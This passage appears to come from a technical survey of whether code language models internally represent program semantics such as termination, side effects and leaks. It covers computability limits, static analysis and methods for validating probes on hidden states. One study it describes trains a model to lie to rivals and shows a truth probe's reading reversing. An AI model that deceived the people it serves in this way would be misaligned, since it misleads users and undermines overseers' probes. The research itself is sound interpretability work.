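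Undecidability also doesn't limit how often a checker can be right. For one standard type of Turing machine, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved in 2006 that an algorithm can decide halting for a share of machines that approaches 100% as the machines get larger. The algorithm succeeds for the uninteresting reason that most randomly generated machines soon run off the end of their memory and stop. A checker's accuracy therefore means little without a description of the programs it was tested on.

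The programs that matter here are the ones people and coding agents write. *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the Computational Complexity blog about teaching the theory of computation, contrasts Rice's theorem with well-designed programs, which people generally understood. It also points out that modern tools solve many practical cases of problems that theorists class as intractable in general. Programmers usually have a reason to expect a loop to end, such as a counter that runs down, and a model may be able to learn those reasons, though experiments are needed to show how well.

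### What one forward pass can compute

A separate limit applies even to decidable questions. In one forward pass, a transformer runs the input through its layers once, so it performs the same number of sequential steps for a ten-line program as for a thousand-line one. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a transformer's numerical precision is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, one forward pass can solve only problems in a complexity class called TC⁰.

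TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits whose gates test whether at least k of their inputs are 1, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the TC⁰ bound on transformers to numerical precision far beyond what is practical.

Following a program line by line may require more than this. Suppose each line of a program rearranges five variables:

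```python
a, b, c, d, e = b, c, a, d, e
a, b, c, d, e = a, c, d, b, e
```

A person can work out the final arrangement by updating a list of five values after every line. Theorists believe that no family of TC⁰ circuits can do this for programs of every length. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested small transformers, most with four layers, on an abstract version of the task with 60 possible rearrangements, where a random guess is right one time in 60. Each sequence contained 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the current arrangement after each step succeeded at every length, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased what they had written. Models trained to answer immediately succeeded only on short sequences, though those with more layers could handle somewhat longer ones.

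He and colleagues also proved that any procedure with a constant number of forward passes has a maximum accuracy set by the task, regardless of training. The same reasoning applies to a linear probe that reads hidden states from one pass over a program. On long enough programs of the five-variable kind, the probe could do no better than guessing, even if the model would find the answer by reasoning in writing. A probe can therefore fail because computing the property takes more sequential steps than one pass provides.

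The claim about the five variables, however, depends on an unproved conjecture. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, as of August 2026 theorists had not even proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The limits also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, which may be longer than any a model encounters.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer with d layers can solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether a path leads from one point in a network to another, for networks of up to 2^((d−20)/2) points. That is 16 points for 28 layers and about 4 million for 64. Basic taint tracking is a graph connectivity problem, with values as the points and data dependences as the connections. The result guarantees that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

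Written reasoning relaxes the limit because each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps, using a somewhat idealised form of attention:

- If the number of written steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little and stays within the problems solvable with logarithmic memory.
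- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can simulate any machine with a fixed number of states, which includes the five-variable task.
- If it can grow as any polynomial of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems in P.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that, for any reasonable budget of r chain-of-thought steps that is at least the input length, and any ε > 0, raising the budget to r^(1+ε) lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. With no limit on steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, but Turing's theorem still applies to them.

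Newer designs loosen the assumption of fixed depth. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) defines a looped transformer as one that passes hidden states repeatedly through the same layers. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had used this method in part of its Astra model. Raschka notes that looping, like ordinary layers, adds computation in the hidden states before the next token appears. With a fixed number of loops, the model still has a fixed depth, so the TC⁰ limit remains. If the number of loops can grow with the input, a model could do more sequential work without writing out the intermediate steps, and probes could detect properties that one ordinary pass cannot compute.

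A program's behaviour can also be predicted without simulating it. The call `f(1000001, False)` makes 500,000 passes through its loop, and a model that wrote down each pass would overflow a context window of 256,000 tokens. But the fact that the input is odd and positive is enough to show that the call halts.

### How static analysers work around undecidability

Static analysers, which infer properties of programs without running them, rely on shortcuts of this kind. An analyser is sound if it never declares a program free of a fault that the program has. Because of Rice's theorem, a sound analyser that always finishes must sometimes answer "unknown" or raise a false alarm. In 1977, Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out abstract interpretation, a general method for building such analysers. The analyser follows the program using descriptions of values instead of actual values. Each description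 must include every value that can occur at that point in the program, but it may also include values that cannot.

To analyse `f` with an even `n`, three descriptions are enough: "even", "odd" and "unknown", which covers both. Subtracting 2 leaves each of them unchanged. Where two paths through the program meet, the analyser keeps their description if they agree and otherwise uses "unknown". It proceeds as follows:

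1. Before the loop, `n` is even.
2. No even number equals 1, so the loop cannot exit and its body runs.
3. After `n = n - 2`, `n` is still even.
4. The description at the top of the loop has not changed, so further passes cannot add anything and the analysis stops.

This calculation proves that `f` never halts on an even number. It also proves that `f` never writes to the log or leaks the secret on these inputs, because the program never reaches the code after the loop. The property "`n` is even" is a witness of the kind listed in the table, because it is true when the run starts and remains true.

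For odd inputs the description stays "odd", which includes 1, so the loop may or may not exit. The analyser has to return "unknown", because `f` halts on 7 but not on −1, and both are odd.

The result depends on the choice of descriptions. An analyser that uses ranges would start `f(4, False)` with `n` between 4 and 4, then 2 and 4, then 0 and 4, and would never finish. The Cousots' remedy, widening, is to jump to a broader description that will hold from then on, such as "at most 4". This guarantees that the analysis ends, but "at most 4" includes 1, so the analyser can no longer prove that the loop runs forever.

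Loss of detail also causes false alarms, as in this function:

```python
def record(n, secret):
    m = n * (n + 1)
    if m % 2 == 1 and secret:
        log.append(n)
```

One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so `m` is always even and the function never writes to the log. But if the parity analyser has no information about `n`, it labels `n`, `n + 1` and their product all as "unknown", so it warns of a possible side effect and a possible leak, neither of which can happen. Analysing even and odd `n` separately removes these false alarms, because the product is even in both cases. Splitting cases takes time, though, and a large program can have too many combinations to consider.

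The decreasing quantity that proves a loop ends is called a ranking function, and an analyser can search for one. For the version of `f` with `while n > 1`, the value of `n` is a ranking function because two statements hold:

- If n > 1, then n > 0, so the quantity is positive whenever the body runs.
- If n > 1, then n − 2 < n, so each pass makes it smaller.

A positive whole number can decrease only finitely many times, so the loop halts on every input. With the original condition, `n != 1`, the argument fails because `n` can be 0 or negative when the body runs. Failing to find a ranking function does not prove that a loop runs forever, but the remaining cases of `f` are easy to settle. If `n` starts odd and positive, it stays odd and positive until it reaches 1, so `n` is again a ranking function and `f` halts. If `n` starts below 1, it stays below 1 and `f` never halts.

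Finding a ranking function may require insight, but a program can check simple conditions like these two automatically. A language model can therefore contribute without anyone having to trust it. The model proposes a proof step or a condition that always holds, and a separate verifier accepts or rejects it. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, call this "generate-and-check" and describe it as the dominant way of using language models in program analysis. If the verifier is correct, a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot cause a false verdict.

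Some questions have no available verifier, such as whether a library with hidden source code is safe to use. Mitchell and Wang propose that a model grade the evidence for and against each such claim as absent, weak or strong. Grades can rise but never fall, so the analysis must eventually stop, for the same reason that the parity analysis does. But the grades are the model's own judgements, so the method lacks the soundness of abstract interpretation.

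## How can one tell that a property is in the model and not in the probe?

A static analyser can prove from the text alone that `f` never halts on an even number. A hidden state usually preserves much of that text, so a powerful enough probe could infer the same thing even if the model had computed nothing about halting, and the researcher would then wrongly attribute the probe's computation to the model.

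A program's text and the rules of its language already determine whether it halts, so a hidden state cannot hold any information about halting that the text lacks. Measuring how much information the hidden states contain therefore cannot show whether the model or the probe worked out the answer. The model's contribution is to work out the answer and store it where a simple calculation can find it, which is why researchers favour linear probes. But even a linear probe can pick up a surface cue. If most programs that loop forever in a dataset contain `!=` and most that halt contain `>`, the probe can usually predict halting from the symbol alone.

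### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied probes that read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the tags were random, a probe could learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They called this a control task and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

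| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear one does almost as well on arbitrary labels. Comparing selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

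A more targeted control breaks the link between the labels and the property but preserves their link to a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used one for probes that predict success or failure from hidden states at different positions in a model's written reasoning. Success rates varied by position, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other. A researcher studying termination could similarly shuffle labels among programs with the same comparison operator. Experiments on Karel programs use a related control, which gives the robot's instructions different meanings.

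Critics have found problems with control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that pure memorisation is the best strategy for Hewitt and Liang's version, so it is a poor test of whether a probe could compute a property by rule. Control accuracy also depends on the model. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the hidden states instead. This measure penalises probes that need a lot of data or a complicated rule.

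High selectivity doesn't rule out surface cues either. A probe that only detects `!=` would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, so it would be highly selective without detecting anything about halting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states genuinely encode the property.

### Baselines and renaming

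The direct test of whether a probe relies on surface cues is to train a second classifier on those cues alone, such as only the variable names or only short runs of characters from the code. The probe has to predict the property more accurately than this classifier does.

A probe should be compared with a random guess among the answers that appear in the input, because a guess among all possible answers is easier to beat. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave language models a list that paired names with tasks, then asked for the task that belonged to one name. A probe on the last layer of one model was right 9.6 times as often as a random guess among all 25 possible tasks, but only 2.3 times as often as a guess among the six tasks in the prompt. Likewise, a probe for the final value of `steps` should beat a guess among the numbers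 that appear in the program.

A baseline rules out only the cues it can use, so researchers also remove cues, most obviously names, and measure the effect. *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, found that every model it tested got worse when neutral names replaced informative ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) goes further and uses misleading names, including the program's own names reshuffled. For example, if `n` and `secret` were swapped throughout `f`, the function would count down `secret` and test `n`, but it would behave exactly as before, and its second argument would still hold the confidential value.

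If a probe's predictions stay the same when the identifiers in a program are renamed, the probe does not depend on those names. It may still depend on operators, comments or layout. Stability is also easy to achieve, since a probe that labels every program safe never changes its prediction.

### Edits and new code

A good probe's output must change when the behaviour changes. Counterfactual edits matter most when two properties coincide in the training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit on ally trials, then tested it on rival trials with a model that always lied to rivals. The AUROC was 0.006, which means the probe's ranking of the trials was almost perfectly reversed.

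On ally trials, the true bit is also the answer the model should give, so the training labels could not distinguish the two. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states. It had about twice as many training examples, which may explain part of the improvement. Leaks and list writes also coincide in a dataset that contains only `f` and the version with `pass`.

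An edit can contain a cue. Changing `!=` to `>` flips whether `f` halts on 4, but a probe might respond to the symbol instead. Both versions halt on 7, so if the probe tracks halting, its prediction should change for 4 but not for 7. The result also depends on how researchers score the probe's response. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, a study of the roles that variables play, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) found probes that ranked the original above the edited version in 81 to 88% of pairs, yet still assigned the old role to about 70% of the edited versions.

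Testing a probe on new languages and repositories can show whether it relies on cues specific to those in its training data. Linear probes in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) identified the programming language almost perfectly at nearly every layer of three models. If a dataset's looping programs are mostly in C and its halting ones mostly in Python, a termination probe can use the language to predict the label. Testing it on a language absent from its training data rules out this shortcut. Wiryadi's split by project likewise rules out cues specific to a repository. Neither test rules out cues that all languages or projects share, such as a loop whose condition is the constant "true".

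Researchers should also train the probe before such tests and then leave it unchanged. Jayabahu compared 14 system prompts given to one model. Probes trained separately for each prompt had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, as if the prompts had changed what the model stored. A single probe trained on a different prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14.

### Swapping hidden states between runs

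A probe could pass all these tests even if the model never used what the probe reads. To test for use, researchers intervene on the hidden states. The copying test suggested earlier for `f` and the version with `>` is an interchange intervention, which copies all or part of one run's hidden state into another run. If the model uses what the probe reads, copying a state from the version with `>` into the run on `f` should change the model's answer about halting on 4 from "no" to "yes".

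Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of answers, across many pairs, that become the one implied by the swapped-in property. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its measures.

Replacing a whole hidden state also transfers everything else in it, including the operator. A narrower swap changes only the part that a probe reads. If the probe's direction w has length 1, and h₁ and h₂ are the hidden states of the two runs, the edited state is

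h₁′ = h₁ + (w · h₂ − w · h₁) w

This replaces h₁'s value along w with h₂'s and leaves the rest of h₁ unchanged. It also helps to take h₂ from a program that halts for a different reason, such as `f` with `n = n - 1`, which counts 4, 3, 2, 1. Both programs then contain `!=`, so if the answer still changes, the operator cannot be the cause.

A changed answer is weak evidence if the edit merely pushed the model towards saying "yes". In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested whether a model would use an edited value in its next step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write down the state of a small abstract system after every move, then altered the model's hidden state at one written value without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered value in 80% and 91% of cases, against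 about 2% for comparable random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

Shih and colleagues also tried a standard steering vector, which produced the target answer in 64% of new cases on one of the tasks. But at most about 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of the hidden state they had identified as holding the value. Steering can therefore produce the target answer without directly changing the variable it appears to change.

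Deleting a probe's direction is another common intervention, but it can mislead because the information may remain in the model. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted the direction that a probe used to read parity (whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). A new probe then read parity with an accuracy of 0.988, compared with 0.987 before the deletion. In a stronger test, Jiang deleted one direction after another until linear probes failed or 100 directions were gone. On parity and a related task, this reduced the models' above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

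Random directions are not always a strict enough control. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced most of one intervention's effect, while a random control with matching statistics barely revealed the problem.

### Decodable but unused

A layer may carry information that later layers don't use, or that they use for something other than the behaviour in question. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, found such a case in Qwen3.5-4B, which they asked to reason in writing about several candidate answers. Just before the model named a wrong candidate, a probe at layer 20 identified that candidate in 91% of cases. A researcher who knew only that the probe was reading an answer might mistakenly conclude that the model had settled on it.

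Han and colleagues then replaced the model's layer-20 state with one from just before it named a different candidate. In 70% of 397 cases, the model named that other candidate next. Its final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any swap. The variable that the probe read accurately therefore strongly affected the next few words but had almost no effect on the final answer. The swap was an exploratory test, so a small effect on the answer remains possible.

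Inspecting a probe's weights does not show what the model uses, because many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions (*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, 2026). In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues broke a truthfulness probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse-autoencoder features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered mainly to the probe and 1% for random features.

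Neuroscientists face the same difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can decode an object's category from much of the human visual system, but that only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object.

### What a failed probe does not show

A linear probe can also miss information that is present. Suppose the loop in `f` started from `p + q`. For positive sums, it would halt only if exactly one of `p` and `q` were odd. A hidden state might store two numbers, each 1 if the corresponding input is odd and 0 if it is even. These numbers determine whether the loop halts, but no linear probe can compute the answer from them. It would have to give (1, 0) and (0, 1) positive scores and (0, 0) and (1, 1) negative ones. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant c, both pairs of scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, which cannot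 be both positive and negative.

A nonlinear probe would succeed here, but it would do the last step of the calculation itself, so the property may again be in the probe and not in the model. Success with a simpler probe is stronger evidence that the model represents the property, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

Trained networks can have this problem too. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) trained a two-layer transformer with a nonlinear output stage to do division modulo 97. The transformer was right about 95% of the time, but a linear probe on the same hidden states was right only about 20%. An ordinary language model has a linear output stage, and Saurez and colleagues argue that any information this stage reads must therefore be in linear form. Their argument does not cover information that only the nonlinear parts of earlier layers use.

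Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that what probes can decode differs from what affects the output in an image model that counts objects. In the middle layers, probes decoded the count poorly from the objects' states, yet swapping those states between images changed the model's count. In the final layers, probes were over 90% accurate on the same objects, but swapping their states had no effect.

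Before reporting that a property is absent, a researcher can add an artificial signal for it and check that the probe detects the signal. Han and colleagues could read the final answer from the last layer, just before a wrong candidate's name, in only 22% of cases, compared with 19% by guessing. When they added an artificial signal for the answer, the probe's accuracy rose to 98% at full strength and 32% at a tenth of that strength. The probe would therefore have detected a fairly weak signal of that form, but it might have missed one in another form.

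Sparse autoencoders need separate caution. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) calculates guaranteed limits on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction of a hidden state can be from the original when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the error grew in later layers. In experiments, replacing a single word could change many of an autoencoder's 20 most active features, although some of this instability came from the models themselves. If a feature for endless loops disappears when names in the code are changed, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder rather than the model's representation.

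### A five-part standard

These checks suggest a five-part standard for claiming that a code model tracks a semantic property. The first four parts concern what a probe reads, and the fifth concerns whether the model uses that information.

1. The labels come from running the programs or from a sound analyser. A finished run is enough to label `f` as halting on 7, but the label for 4 needs the parity argument, and a label for a leak needs a comparison of two runs.
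2. The probe beats baselines that receive only surface features of the code. A dataset with only `f` and the version with `>` is no test of this, because a classifier that looks for `!=` gets every termination label right. Asking about single inputs and including `f(7, False)`, which halts despite the `!=`, defeats that classifier.
3. The probe's verdict flips under counterfactual edits that change its property, and only under those. Changing `!=` to `>` should flip the verdict on termination but not the one on leaks. Changing `if secret` to `if True` should flip the verdict on leaks but not the one on side effects, and changing `log.append(steps)` to `steps = 0` should do the opposite.
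4. The verdict is stable under renaming and correct on new code. It should not change when `secret` becomes `verbose`, or when `secret` and `n` trade names. For a Java version of `f`, which also halts on −1, the verdict should follow Java's rules.
5. Interventions change the model's behaviour as the semantics predicts. The call `f(4, True)` never reaches the line that writes to the log. If a researcher edits the hidden state so that it represents the call as halting, the model should answer that the call finishes and that the log grows. After the same edit to `f(4, False)`, it should answer that the call finishes and the log stays the same. An edit that only pushed the model towards "yes" would make it say that the log grows in both cases.

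## Do models represent the state of a program as it runs?

Termination, side effects and leaks all depend on what a program does when it runs. If a code model's hidden states held the successive values of `n` and `steps` during `f(7, False)`, the model would have most of the information needed to determine that the call halts and returns 3. Researchers first looked for such states using a language simple enough for them to control all the data the model received.

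### A robot on a grid

For *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on programs in Karel, a language for controlling a robot. The robot moves around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and markers. The programs used five instructions: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. The `move` instruction takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way. Jin and Rinard left out Karel's loops and conditionals, so every program ran each of its instructions once, in order.

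They generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text consisted of the five starting grids and the five resulting grids, followed by the program. The text never showed where the robot was partway through the program. For each of 10,000 new programs, the trained model received the starting and resulting grids and had to write a program that turned each starting grid into its result. It succeeded in 92.4% of cases.

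While the model wrote, Jin and Rinard ran its unfinished program on the five starting grids. After each instruction, they recorded the direction the robot faced, its position relative to its starting square, and whether it faced an obstacle. They took the hidden state from which the model chose that instruction, averaged it across all layers, and trained probes to predict the three facts from the average. The geometric mean of the three accuracies was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer, and 82.3% for a probe with two.

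The probes' scores rose as the model learned to write correct programs. For the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and about 10% of them were correct. In the third quarter it wrote more varied programs, but only 25% were correct by the end of that quarter. In the last quarter, more than 90% were. The probes scored lowest in the third quarter and then improved with the model. Over the second half of training, the linear probe's score accounted for 90% of the variation in the share of correct programs. Scores from the first half of training mean little. At one point the model answered every prompt with nine `pickMarker` instructions, so the robot never moved and the probe had almost nothing to learn.

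Memory alone cannot explain the scores. Every training program had at least six instructions, so the model never saw the result of a shorter one. Yet the strongest probe read the robot's position correctly 93.3% of the time after one instruction and 74.9% after five. The 93.3% overstates the probe's ability, because only one instruction in five moves the robot, so guessing that it has not moved will often be right. Accuracy continued to fall, to 62.9% after eight instructions, as one would expect if the model followed the program step by step and its errors accumulated. The model probably recalled some answers as well, since the linear probe's accuracy for direction jumped from 51.5% after five instructions to 59.9% after six, the length at which the training examples begin.

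Jin and Rinard also tested whether the hidden states encode the effects of instructions that the model has yet to write. They compared the probes with a baseline that takes the program's true current state and predicts that it won't change. One instruction ahead, the baseline scored 83.9% and the best probe scored 79.2%. Two instructions ahead, the best probe did slightly better than the baseline, with 77.3% to 75.6%.

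This comparison disadvantages the probes, because the baseline starts from the true state, while a probe has to read it from the hidden states. A probe that could only read the current state and repeat it would score roughly 69% one instruction ahead (82.3% of 83.9%), if its errors were independent. The best probe scored higher, so the hidden states probably contain some information about what comes next. That information may be only the robot's destination, which the model can find in the resulting grids in its prompt.

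### Giving the instructions new meanings

A hidden state might hold only a copy of the starting grids and the instructions so far, in which case the probe would be running the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and the hidden states but changed what the instructions meant. In one version, `turnLeft` and `turnRight` swapped meanings. In a more extreme version, all five instructions got new meanings, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left. They reran every program under the new meanings, then trained new probes to predict the new robot states from the old hidden states. If the hidden states held only the grids and instructions, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

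| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did worse under the new meanings, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the model itself represents the robot's state. But some drops were small, such as the strongest probe's loss of 1.7 points when left and right were swapped. Jin and Rinard expected this version to be a demanding control, because on a grid without obstacles the swapped program traces a mirror image of the real path, and a probe that can read the real position can learn to reflect it. A small drop is therefore consistent both with the model representing the state and with the probe working it out.

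Changing all five meanings produced larger drops, but it also gave the probe a harder problem. Under the real meanings, two of the five instructions turn the robot, and the two marker instructions affect none of the three facts. Under the new meanings, four of the five turn it. A probe that had only the list of instructions would have more turns to add up, and might do worse for that reason alone. Consistent with this, the linear probe's losses in a follow-up experiment were mostly on direction. After two instructions, it lost 25 points on direction, 4 on position and 1 on obstacles.

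In the main experiment, the prompt includes the true resulting grids, which could have helped the probe because they hold more information about the robot's real path than about the path with left and right swapped. In the follow-up, Jin and Rinard also blanked out these grids and fed the model the original programs. The strongest probe still scored 82.5% at reading the robot's state after the latest instruction, but it scored 82.4% with left and right swapped. The linear probe's drop from the swap shrank from 4.5 points to 0.7. The model may have behaved unusually, because the blank grids were unlike anything in its training. Still, this cleanest version of the control barely distinguishes what the model computes from what the probe computes.

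The lower score is therefore more reliable, because a linear probe can do little calculation of its own. With the resulting grids visible, it lost 6 to 10 points when the meanings changed. It is unclear how much of the larger probes' extra accuracy comes from the model. Jin and Rinard also did not edit the hidden states during a run, so the experiment does not test the last part of the five-part standard, whether the model uses what the probe reads. The programs had no loops or branches, so they all halted.

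### Python programs in larger models

Models trained on ordinary code are harder to study, because no experimenter chose their training data. The most detailed measurements come from Chen and colleagues, who compared when a probe could read a program's answer with when the model's own layers could use it. They tested sixteen models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 24,300 programs with random names and single-digit answers. One program starts with `a` = 3 and `b` = 4 and runs `a, b = b, a + 1` four times. The pair becomes (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and then (5, 6), so the answer, the final value of `a`, is 5.

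On average, the right digit first became readable between 10% and 19% of the way through the layers, depending on the kind of program, and usable between 42% and 52%. A first correct reading can be luck, because the probes' accuracy in the first 15% of the layers was as low as 20% for some models and tasks. The main findings held when Chen and colleagues required correct readings in two or three layers in a row, but neighbouring layers have similar states, so a lucky reading could repeat. The earliest readings also came from programs that pass a value along without changing it, where the probe only has to pick out a digit that already appears in the text.

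Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often answered wrongly even when the right digit had become usable at some layer. On arithmetic programs, this happened in 36% of cases, while in 26% the digit became usable and the model answered correctly. On nested function calls, the more common failure was that the digit never became usable (43% of cases). Longer computations made both problems worse. As the calls went from one level deep to three, the share of programs where the digit became usable and the model answered correctly fell from 61.1% to 2.5%.

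Chen and colleagues also edited hidden states during runs, which Jin and Rinard did not. When the model had lost a usable answer, they mixed the earlier hidden state back into a later layer of the same run. This restored the correct output in 48% of cases on average, so the earlier state held an answer the model could use.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B favoured the right answer more strongly when a program updated two variables in a loop than when it spelled out the same updates line by line. Much of the difference arose in two late layers, in the components that process each token separately. A second edit copied those components' outputs from the loop run into the matching line-by-line run. This closed 83% of the gap in the score for the right answer and corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying outputs from an unrelated program closed 30% of the gap and corrected none.

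These results concern the program's final answer, not its intermediate states. A model could get 5 in the example by noticing that four updates add 2 to each variable, without ever representing the pair (4, 5). In a more direct test, Ravulapalli and Chadha trained probes to read a variable's final value after execution in four code models. The probes scored only 0.9 to 1.2 times the stricter baseline, which was to guess among the candidates in the prompt. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' best probes for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were right on 72% to 96% of programs, depending on the kind of program. The two teams used different programs and measures, so it is hard to say how far their results disagree.

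### Training on the states themselves

Ordinary source code rarely shows a program's intermediate states, which may limit what a model can learn from it. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) studied this problem using recurrent networks, which carry a running summary from one token to the next. One such network, a variant of DeltaNet, learned to follow long sequences of rearrangements from code whose `print` statements revealed the intermediate states. In real programs, a branch may also depend on a random number or an outside service's reply. A model then cannot compute the next state and can at best track the possible states and their probabilities.

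Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team put program states directly into the training data of Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model described in *CWM* (2025). The team collected more than 120 million Python functions, generated inputs for them and recorded the local variables as each line ran. It added traces from solutions to programming contests and from the test suites of more than 21,000 builds of real software projects. The team then trained the model to predict each trace from the source code. A trace alternates between the values of the local variables and the line that Python runs next.

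The team also had another language model rewrite traces as step-by-step descriptions in English, to make the knowledge easier to use in ordinary reasoning. They kept the about 75 million descriptions whose final output matched the real one.

The recorded traces leave out global variables and effects outside the program. A trace of `f(5, True)` would show the line `log.append(steps)` but not the change to `log`.

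CWM scores 94.3% on CruxEval Output, a benchmark in which a model is given a short Python function and an input and must predict what the function returns. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 50.5% on 200 of the same questions when it had to answer immediately. The traces may not explain the whole gap, because CWM is also more than four times as large and went through extensive reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics. CruxEval scores only the returned value, so it does not measure how often the predicted intermediate states are correct.

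CWM is also harder to use as evidence about hidden states because a model that writes out each state can read it back from its own text, so it can predict traces well without holding more than the next state internally. However, Shih and colleagues' edits to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B showed that such a model can also carry a value in its hidden states.

### Changing the rules of the language

If a model follows a program's semantics, we might expect it to still predict the program's results when those semantics change. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* by keeping programs fixed and changing the rules of the language. They used a small version of C and put its complete formal rules in the prompt. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracted, `-` added and `<` meant "greater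 than". In another, they replaced the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which is very unlikely to have appeared in the models' training code. Each model had to give the final values of all the variables.

The eleven models included GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. As a check, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked them to match formal rules with plain-English descriptions, and most got nearly all of them right. The table gives accuracy on 162 short human-written programs, with the variable names replaced by random strings. The models were given "small-step" rules here, each describing a single elementary operation.

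| Model | Ordinary rules | Operators swapped | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 77% | 2% | 48% |
| Qwen 32B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |

Thimmaiah and colleagues interpret the sharp drop in accuracy under swapped operators as evidence that models often rely on associations from training instead of the rules in the prompt. But QwQ ran 86% of the programs correctly when they used Caucasian Albanian letters (last column), which had no prior meaning for it. It could therefore apply rules from the prompt when they didn't conflict with meanings it had already learned. When `+` meant subtraction, it was right 7% of the time, most likely because it still ran the programs but used the operators' usual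 meanings.

The notation used for the rules also mattered. With a second, coarser notation, QwQ's accuracy on the same swapped programs was 71%. A model that could not set aside the usual meaning of `+` should have failed with both notations.

Even the strongest models made many mistakes on longer programs. On machine-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 69% with the ordinary rules and 39% with swapped operators, while GPT-5-mini's was 55% and 17%.

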